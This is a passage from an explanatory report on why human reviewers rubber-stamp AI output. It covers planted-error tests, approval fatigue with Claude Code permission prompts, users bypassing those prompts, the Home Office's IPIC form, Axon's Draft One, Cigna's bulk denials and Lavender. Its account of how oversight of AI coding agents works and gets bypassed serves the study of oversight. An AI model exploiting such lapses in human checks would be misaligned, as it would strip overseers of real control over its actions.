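Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. People who generally rated themselves highly were not measurably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ratings. An office could therefore learn something by asking a reviewer which of today's cases she checked least well, but not by comparing her self-rating with a colleague's.

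Participants caught almost twice the share of defects in the second round, after seeing their results from the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results more often. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". This is encouraging for training reviewers with known errors, but practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

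A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a finding to rely on.

The experiment used only short tasks with artificial defects, and one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The overall 39% is therefore not an estimate of the share of defects that professional programmers catch at work. The experiment is stronger evidence that a reviewer can miss a defect despite feeling confident and leaving a record full of activity.

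### Review time and other signals

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have come after they found the defect, because they then had to repair the code and test it again. Managers may still be drawn to review time as a measure because it is easy to record.

Review times are also misleading when compared across different kinds of work. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping gym classes and caught its silent defect only once in twelve attempts. They spent 6.1 minutes on the billing task and caught the defect nine times out of twelve. A long review may just mean the case was difficult, so an office should compare times only between similar cases.

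The time someone spends on a file is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Most people need about eight minutes to read a 2,000-word file, so someone who approves one ten seconds after first opening it has not read it. If she approves it after ten minutes, she may have read every word or been doing something else. An office can reasonably use very short times to choose which approvals to recheck.

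Participants also paused more on tasks where they fixed the silent defect. They went without typing for 62% of the time on those tasks, compared with 43% on the others. The researchers could not see what people were thinking in these pauses, but reading the code or working out a test would produce the same pattern. How fast people typed and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish the two groups of tasks. Software that rewards constant activity could therefore penalise people who stop to think.

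The participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing. Some eye movements seemed to differ between caught and missed defects, but when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures, most of these differences disappeared and one reversed. The watch's measures did not reliably separate caught defects from missed ones, or even correct code from faulty code. The pulse sensor in the glasses was too noisy to use.

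Eye and heart measures did not reliably identify good review even in a laboratory, so an office has little reason to collect them. Collecting them would also raise the objection that monitoring reviewers is surveillance. Few people want an employer to record their pulse while they work, and a manager could use the data for purposes unrelated to review. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar found that electronic monitoring at work was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly higher stress, and had practically no relationship with performance.

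The objection is weaker against tests of the work itself. The family whose grant depends on a review has an interest in knowing that the review works, and an office can check this without watching anyone's eyes. The office should tell reviewers that it tests them, explain how it will use the results, and keep the results out of routine pay decisions. Reporting results only for whole teams would give individuals more protection, but it would also hide a reviewer who approves everything unread. That seems too great a risk where a missed error can do serious harm.

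### Planted errors

An office could estimate how many errors get through by asking an expert to recheck a random sample of approvals. This tests real work but requires a large sample when errors are rare. If the expert rechecked 500 approvals by each reviewer in the opening example, she would expect to find about five bad ones from the reviewer who rejects at random and one from the reviewer who reads, a difference so small that it could easily be luck.

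When the office plants errors, it already knows which cases are bad. If it gave each reviewer 20 planted bad requests, the random reviewer would probably catch one or none, and the other would catch about 16. Twenty cases are enough to tell the two reviewers apart, but too few for a precise score. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 might have a true catch rate between about 56% and 94%.

The grants office could take the mistaken refusal from the back-payment case, change the names and dates, and put it in the caseworker's queue. If she approved it, the software would stop the letter and record a miss. By the earlier calculation, planted errors can also make careful reading worth her time.

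Planted errors have to resemble the real ones in kind and difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed such large differences when they piloted the tasks. An office could judge its reviewers excellent or careless depending on whether it planted only easy errors or only the hardest ones. Reusing mistakes that the AI system has made is a good way to avoid this problem, although it leaves out mistakes that nobody has ever caught.

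A reviewer can also miss a planted error because she doesn't know the rule it breaks, so a manager should ask her what she looked at before deciding whether she needs training, more time or a warning.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted errors in this way for more than two decades. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine's software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags will be affected. When she reports a threat, the machine shows her whether it was projected, and it also alerts her if she misses a projected one. Missing it endangers nobody because the weapon isn't in the bag, and the machine records the miss.

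In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether these records could fairly measure individual screeners. Their results favoured combining data over a period long enough to give a large sample. They also recommended using a large library of realistic threats and accounting for how hard each image was. A knife is much harder to spot from an unusual angle or underneath a laptop, so a few hard images could make a good screener look poor.

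Projection may help screeners as well as test them. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Real bombs are far rarer than that. Projection makes threats appear more often, which may keep screeners looking if they can't tell projected threats from real ones. If so, screeners who score well while projection is running may do worse once the airport turns it off.

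The method has weaknesses. If the library is small, screeners come to recognise the pictures. An inserted image may have visible edges or sit where a real object could not fit, so screeners learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon. The score doesn't measure how well they detect types of threat that are missing from the library. Projection also tests only whether the screener notices something on the screen, not whether her colleague then searches the bag properly.

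An office that reviews AI drafts would face similar problems. A planted case might stand out because its reference number is out of sequence or the applicant has no earlier correspondence. Creating a convincing file takes much more work than adding a picture to an X-ray, especially if reviewers can phone the applicant. Errors are easiest to plant when a case is self-contained, such as a document to summarise or a block of code.

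### Gaming the measures

People may also game any measure that affects their pay or reputation. A target for the override rate is the easiest to game, because a reviewer can reject cases at random. The reviewer in the opening example would meet a 3% target this way while rejecting 297 good requests and approving 97 bad ones. A minimum review time is almost as easy to game, since she can leave the file open while she does something else.

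Planted errors are harder to game. If the planted cases look like all the others, the simplest way to find the errors is to read every case properly. A reviewer could reject everything slightly unusual, but her false-alarm rate would rise. She could also warn her colleagues about planted cases she recognises, so the office should give each reviewer different planted cases and replace them often. It can publish its catch rate and explain its method without revealing which errors it plants.

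Reviewers may still learn what kind of error to expect and, as with the payslip question, skim the rest of the file. To check for this, the office can keep rechecking a small random sample of real approvals. If reviewers catch more and more of the planted errors while the expert finds as many real errors as before, the reviewers have probably learned what the planted errors look like.

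## How does the design of a workflow make people approve without reading?

A reviewer who catches a small share of errors may still be capable of reading carefully. Whether she does depends partly on how often the workflow requires her input, how much extra work disagreeing creates for her, and what she has to enter before she can move on. The people who build the workflow decide these things, usually with speed or record-keeping in mind.

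### Repeated prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which could mean dozens or even hundreds of decisions a day. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

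Neither figure proves that people weren't reading, since most of the commands may well have been safe. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have proposed better commands by August, or the two counts may cover different users.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. That is probably part of the reason, but plans also give people more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way for a user to ask for one closer to what she wanted. When a permission prompt shows her a command that deletes a folder, she has to work out whether anything in the folder matters.

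Anthropic then tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated check decides on each action in place of the user.

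The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that the check had allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
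| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection beyond the software check. They rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to spot too.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue but isn't conclusive, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the researchers chose when to show the command or how many testers were in each group. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them, so the late group may contain more people who were never reading.

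Even before they had seen many prompts, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work, and some may not have recognised the danger.

They also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a command that wiped a practice environment wouldn't have hurt them. Developers have more to lose at work, and some do stop dangerous commands. One of Anthropic's test sets consists of 52 real actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, which would have raised the figure. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what working developers catch, but it is good evidence that an approval can mean very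 little.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them.

### Evidence from real work

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, about the level of deleting rows from a company's live database.

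This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, for example, the share with serious harm would look lower even if auto mode prevented no harm. Anthropic also doesn't report checking the model's grades against human ones.

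Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. However, Anthropic acknowledged in the March article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. It compares auto mode with habitual clicking, which is a narrower question than whether software should replace a human step.

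Jessica Ancker and colleagues found independent evidence on repetition in a 2017 study of how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders in their electronic records. Each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert over time.

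A clinician who ignores a reminder and a developer who approves a command are both doing what lets them get on with their work. Ancker's study observed real practice and didn't assign reminders at random, so patients with complicated conditions may account for some of the effect. Its findings still make it more plausible that the decline in Anthropic's experiment was real. They also suggest that how many requests people get, and how many of those are repeats, matter more than how long people have used the system.

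### How users avoid the prompts

Many Claude Code users have turned off some of the prompts. One way is to write an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a program to do almost anything a shell command could.

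Users can also click "don't ask again" or switch to a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had done one or the other, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

A "don't ask again" button lets one click approve every later command of the same kind. A developer who clicks it on her fortieth prompt of the afternoon makes that decision when she is hardly reading. Nobody pretends to review the commands that then run automatically. But an employer whose policy states that a developer approves every command would be mistaken, and might not find out until something went badly wrong.

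The workarounds also affect the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts people still see. Users with broad allow-rules have removed many routine requests, so they might reject more of what remains. The users most willing to approve anything may have stopped seeing prompts altogether.

### What developers check instead

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Most of the oversight they described happened before or after the agent's work. Beforehand, they set limits, discussed plans with the agent and broke large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed.

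Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers didn't need to watch the agent closely on small tasks, because it finished quickly and they could test the result. If so, a prompt before every command requires attention when developers are least inclined to give it. That would help explain why they reject so many plans but so few commands.

The interviews also revealed four shortcuts in reviewing finished work:

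- Treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. One developer said he looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between.
- Treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- Glancing over the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.

The shortcuts save time by replacing the work with something easier to read. This can be reasonable. One developer argued that nobody needs to read the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the customer wants. The second condition is hard to meet, as *Looks Fine to Me* showed with defects that passed the supplied checks. Checking the agent's work against the agent's explanation of it is even riskier, because one misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way.

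Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he admitted that he was no judge of Go. He had put in the effort of a careful review but couldn't have recognised many of the errors, and a log of his reading time wouldn't have shown that. A third developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but their agreement is useful evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

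Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations", not laziness, though at first one of the researchers saw them as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. Both views seem right. A developer who skims a prototype that nobody will rely on is using her time well, and several interviewees relaxed their checks only for this kind of work. One interviewee who worked on a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues would ask him in meetings exactly how the code worked.

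The sample limits how far these findings extend. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 described their own habits in interviews in the summer of 2025. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may have far more to review at the end and no easy way to tell which part to read first.

Some developers also said that when they rejected an agent's work and asked for a fix, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

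### When disagreeing takes more work

Some workflows build this kind of burden into the form. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant's case. The Home Office told the ICO, the country's data-protection regulator, that the tool selects cases using "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. Eastern Eye (2024) dates its introduction to 2019–2020.

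The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool, and received some after it complained to the ICO. The training materials mention recommendations about deportation, immigration bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens wanting to stay in the UK. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* explains that officials have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. Asian Lite (2024) adds that accepting takes one click, plus a confirmation that the official has updated the case on other Home Office systems.

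According to the documents, an official also has longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. This might make rejecting feel safer, but it means she has less time to correct an acceptance she regrets.

Officials told reporters that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. The Home Office declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used for electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International argues in its 94-page submission that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. IPIC still appears to be in use. An October 2026 UA.News article, *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, relays a Guardian story about a new Open Rights Group report that includes IPIC among the department's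 systems.

The documents show how the form works but not how much it changes officials' decisions. Privacy International's article doesn't give the share of recommendations that officials accept, or the share that are wrong. The Home Office could defend requiring a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. An official who rejects a recommendation might be acting on prejudice or a whim, and a written reason lets a manager check. When she accepts, the rule that produced the recommendation already supplies a reason of sorts. That defence works only if the recommendations are usually right, and it doesn't help a migrant whose record contains a mistake. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which officials' records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

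A medical trial shows that having to write a reason can change what people decide. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions at 47 American primary-care practices and published the results in 2016. One measure required doctors to type a justification when they prescribed antibiotics for an illness the drugs don't help. The justification went into the patient's record, and if the doctor left it blank, a note that none was given appeared there instead. With this measure, the prescribing rate at visits for these illnesses fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. The rate also fell at practices without any of the measures, so the researchers attributed about seven percentage points of the drop to the justification.

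In that trial, the extra work discouraged a choice that was usually wrong, whereas IPIC's form discourages rejecting a recommendation whether or not it is right. The trial doesn't show how large the effect would be in an immigration office, or whether the doctors were put off by the typing or by the thought of a colleague reading it. But given its result, it is hard to regard a form that requires reasons for only one choice as neutral.

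The demand can also discourage reading. In the earlier example of the grants office, a reviewer lost an average of 30 minutes for each fault she missed. If rejecting a faulty draft takes her ten minutes, she saves 20 minutes by catching the fault. But if she has to write a reason, ring a manager and read a new draft, rejecting it might take 40 minutes. She would then lose ten minutes by catching the fault instead of missing it, even if careful reading took no time.

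Unequal effort probably matters most when the reviewer is unsure. A reviewer who is certain that a refusal is wrong may write the explanation out of conscience, but one who only suspects it has to decide whether to spend 40 minutes on a suspicion. She can approve the draft without feeling dishonest.

The options on the screen can have a similar effect. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that sorts students' requests for support and gives staff a summary with three buttons: approve, edit or refer. There is no button for "this is wrong", so a member of staff who thinks the system has misunderstood the student must rewrite the answer or pass the case to someone else, while dozens of other requests wait.

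### Doctors who disagree with an AI tool

Disagreeing can also leave the reviewer more exposed to blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, justify forgoing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the tool turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and she may be liable.

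This pressure could persist even if the hospital asked for a one-line reason whether the doctor accepted or rejected the tool's advice. She would still know that an unnecessary biopsy rarely leads to awkward questions, while missing a cancer that a computer had flagged very probably would. She might examine the scan closely, correctly conclude that no biopsy was needed, and follow the tool anyway, in which case the record would make it look as if she had reviewed the scan carefully and agreed with the tool.

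Toro-Tobon argues that relying on clinicians in this way shifts responsibility for safety from the companies that develop AI tools to doctors who are already short of time and attention. The argument, published in the BMJ, is based on an example that doesn't show how often doctors defer to the tool. There is also a case for making a cancer warning harder to dismiss, because missing a cancer is usually worse than doing a needless biopsy. Whether the extra burden is justified depends on which mistake does more harm and how often the tool is right. If the tool raises many false alarms, the burden falls mostly on doctors who are right to dismiss its warnings.

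### Compulsory entries

An office could even out the effort of agreeing and disagreeing by requiring people to enter something in either case. The caseworker's text box does this, but she fills it with "subject to applicable policy". Police-report software is a more elaborate example.

Axon's Draft One uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency*, published in July 2025 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used police records and Axon's manuals to describe how it worked. The draft contained gaps in square brackets for details missing from the recording, and the officer could fill in these gaps or delete them. She was also supposed to correct any mistakes. After signing an acknowledgement that she had used Draft One, reviewed the report and made the edits needed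 to match her own recollection, she could copy the text into her report.

Axon also offered police departments an optional setting that put a nonsensical sentence into the draft for the officer to find and remove. This simple planted error would catch an officer who read nothing, but real mistakes in a police report are likely to sound sensible. Suppose two brothers are arguing and the draft attributes a threat to the wrong one, because the software had only their voices to tell them apart. An officer scanning for nonsense could easily miss that mistake. If she knows that each draft contains one absurd sentence, she may also stop reading once she has found it. A department that mainly wants faster reports can leave the setting off.

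The bracketed gaps have a similar weakness. They usefully show the officer where information is missing, such as what somebody was wearing, but the wrongly attributed threat has no brackets around it. An officer can fill every gap, and so finish all the visible work, without questioning a single complete sentence.

Like the caseworker's tick, the officer's signed acknowledgement is false if she hasn't reviewed the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation didn't measure how many officers signed without reading. That would be hard to do because, as its main finding showed, Draft One didn't keep the original draft. Once the officer had copied the text and closed the window, nobody could compare the draft with the final report to see what she had changed. A senior product manager at Axon said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create more "disclosure headaches" for police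 and prosecutors.

A court may need to know whether a damaging phrase in a report came from the officer's memory or from Draft One. Without the original draft, no one can check, and an officer who is challenged about the phrase could blame the software. Supervisors also can't measure whether officers are correcting their drafts. One could argue that the drafts are like rough notes and that only the signed report matters as evidence, but an officer's rough notes are at least in her own words.

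California has since closed this gap for its police. Since January 2026, state law has required departments that use AI to write reports to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The officer must also sign a statement that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. A supervisor can now compare both versions with the camera footage and see whether the officer corrected the draft's attribution of the threat to the wrong brother.

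## How do time limits and caseload affect review?

Even a form that makes agreeing and disagreeing equally easy takes time to use properly. Suppose the caseworker in the grants office works an eight-hour day and spends 30% of it on breaks, meetings and phone calls, which leaves 336 minutes for reviewing drafts. If a careful review takes six minutes, she can do 56 a day. If the AI system sends her 200, she has an average of one minute and 41 seconds for each.

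Telling her to be careful doesn't change this, because 200 careful reviews would take 20 hours. If she reads 56 drafts properly and leaves the rest, 144 families wait and another 200 drafts arrive tomorrow. She could clear the queue in a day by reading 51 drafts properly and skimming the other 149 in ten seconds each. If careful reading catches 80% of faults and skimming catches 10%, as in the earlier example, she would catch about 28% of the faults overall, unless she could tell in advance which drafts were risky. The office would need four reviewers to catch the full 80%.

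Without monitoring anyone, a manager can calculate the most time reviewers could have spent on the average case by dividing the minutes available by the number of cases closed. If that is less than the time it takes to read a file, some files went unread, even if every one was signed.

AI makes long review queues more likely. When caseworkers wrote decisions themselves, the time it took to write them limited how many needed checking. An AI system can draft 200 as easily as 50, so the person who checks them becomes the bottleneck.

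### Bulk denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the American health insurer Cigna used to process claims. The program compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of treatments Cigna accepted for it. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, said in an interview that OPB carried that Cigna automatically approved some of the claims that matched, while others went into a batch for denial.

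Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, repeats a former Cigna doctor's remark: "We literally click and submit." The doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica they expect those doctors to examine patient records.

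At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor with 336 usable minutes a day could finish them in 18 working days. At five minutes each, the same denials would take 25,000 hours and keep about 106 doctors busy for the whole two months. Five minutes is close to the four that Cigna's own dashboards allowed in early 2022 for deciding a request for advance approval, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group.

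Cigna replied that the system paid claims quickly and left its doctors more time for complex cases. It added that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used in-network providers. The first point is a fair defence of automatic approvals, since patients lose nothing when the insurer pays quickly, but a weaker defence of denials. Cigna could argue that a doctor learns little from a patient's file if the plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. But then the program's list decided the claim, and the doctor's name on the denial suggested a medical judgement that nobody had made.

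PxDx let doctors deny claims without opening the files, so extra hours alone would probably not have changed much. Their situation differed from that of the caseworker with 200 drafts, who might read them in a hurry.

Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. In a follow-up article, ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had written to the company about PxDx. The article cites figures for requests for advance approval, where about 80% of challenged denials were reversed. Rodgers wrote that if these figures were "at all illustrative", policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should cover. The figures may be a poor guide to PxDx denials overall, because people with strong cases are more likely to challenge a denial.

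The Hospitalist reported in 2023 that two Cigna members had sued the company in federal court in California, arguing that it had failed to give insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of the members' legal claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews had happened as the members alleged.

### Reported 20-second checks in Gaza

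In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza (extract in Longreads, 2024). According to his intelligence sources, Lavender marked tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. They said that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

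One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve about 1,000 names in a 336-minute day. If 10% were wrong, Lavender should not have marked about 100 of those people. Checking that a target was male could catch only the cases in which Lavender had marked a woman. If Lavender had confused a militant with another man of the same name, the officer would not have caught the error this way, even if he had spent five minutes on the check.

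The army disputes this account. In a response quoted by The Conversation, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports the army's claim that the system only helps to manage intelligence and shows correlations in the data. The army also rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

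These statements don't entirely contradict Abraham's sources, because the army described its rules and the sources described what they had done. Reviewers could have broken the rules. But the sources were anonymous, and the army has not published records showing how long reviews took. The 20-second figure is a serious allegation that nobody has independently confirmed.

The number of targets makes it more plausible that reviews were short. Fortune (2024) noted that the army had historically allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment identified the target as a senior Hamas operative. A list of tens of thousands would require far more such assessments. The Conversation cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". RUSI suggests that pressure to approve many targets, automation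 bias and fatigue are likely causes of such hurried checks.

### Affidavits signed by the thousand

American mortgage lending had a similar problem without any AI. To repossess a home through the courts, a lender usually had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirmed what the borrower owed. In 2010, lawyers defending a homeowner in Maine questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed up to about 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month without reading everything in them or knowing for himself that it was true. At that maximum, with 21 working days of 336 minutes, he would have had about 42 seconds for each. Employees of other lenders gave similar testimony, and the practice became known as "robo-signing".

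GMAC Mortgage halted evictions in 23 states but said that the problem was procedural and the facts in the affidavits were accurate. Federal regulators later examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies, and their 2011 report partly supports this claim. The regulators found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, but that some foreclosures still should not have gone ahead, for example because bankruptcy law protected the borrower.

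Stephan could therefore sign affidavits all month without reading them and usually be right. The errors harmed a small number of borrowers with unusual cases, whom a careful reading might have protected. In 2012, GMAC's parent company and four large banks agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It required the companies to base future affidavits on a review of the borrower's records.

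The table shows how many items one person could approve in a 336-minute day at each of these speeds.

| | Time per item | Items per day |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review at the grants office | 6 minutes | 56 |
| The same office with 200 drafts | 1 minute 41 seconds | 200 |
| Affidavits, from Stephan's testimony | about 42 seconds | about 480 |
| Lavender targets, as +972 reported | about 20 seconds | about 1,000 |
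| PxDx denials | 1.2 seconds | 16,800 |

### Does more time help?

We can't tell from the documented cases what reviewers would have caught with more time. Experiments that vary the time allowed come closer to answering this.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences, along with an AI prediction. After training, each person made 36 predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI prediction, so that it conflicted with the facts shown. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the unaltered predictions about 10% of the time under every time limit.

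The evidence for this apparent benefit is limited. Each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each speed, and the estimated gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, was less encouraging. The AI now made its own mistakes, partly because it lacked three of the ten facts that people could see. Rastogi and colleagues gave one group 25 seconds per student when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds otherwise. In theory, this makes the best use of limited time because people can think hardest where the AI is least reliable.

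These are the results for students on whom the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

| Group | Time allowed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

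When the AI's prediction was wrong, people who worked alone were right far more often than people who had the same 25 seconds but saw the prediction first. Evidently 25 seconds was enough to work out the answer, but seeing the wrong prediction led people away from it. Extra time alone made almost no difference. Telling people that the AI had low confidence did help, although the experiment can't show whether this would have worked without the extra time. Across all the students, every group scored between 61% and 62%.

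More time can do harm if it leads reviewers to reject correct advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. If extra time makes reviewers reject 19 percentage points more of its wrong answers, as in the first experiment, they gain 1.9 correct decisions per 100 cases. If it also makes them reject 2.1 percentage points more of its right answers, they lose that gain. An organisation might still give reviewers more time if a missed error does much more damage than a needless rejection.

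Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, put people under time pressure without enforcing a cutoff. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens, and some saw a 60-second countdown on each puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

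In the main experiment, with 316 participants, people who saw the AI's answer first had an overreliance rate of 41% without time pressure and 59% with it. Under pressure they took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, but their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. So a hurried person may well do better with AI than without it, and an emergency department could reasonably accept more overreliance in exchange for speed. These results are less reassuring for a checkpoint meant to catch the AI's errors.

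An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, switched the clock on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked under pressure kept working quickly after the clock disappeared. If office work is similar, a reviewer who learns to skim during a busy month may keep skimming when the queue gets shorter. The experiment did not show a significant increase in overreliance, possibly because hurried habits carried over into the sessions without a clock.

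The effect of time pressure also depends on when it comes. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. People in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, and at most checkpoints that answer is the AI's draft.

The participants in these experiments were all online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, with everything they needed on one screen. A real reviewer may need several minutes just to open the documents. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to cases where reviewers have no time to read and clearly need more. They do suggest that once people have enough time to work out the answer, extra time won't reliably stop a wrong answer on the screen from influencing them.

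### Repeated alerts

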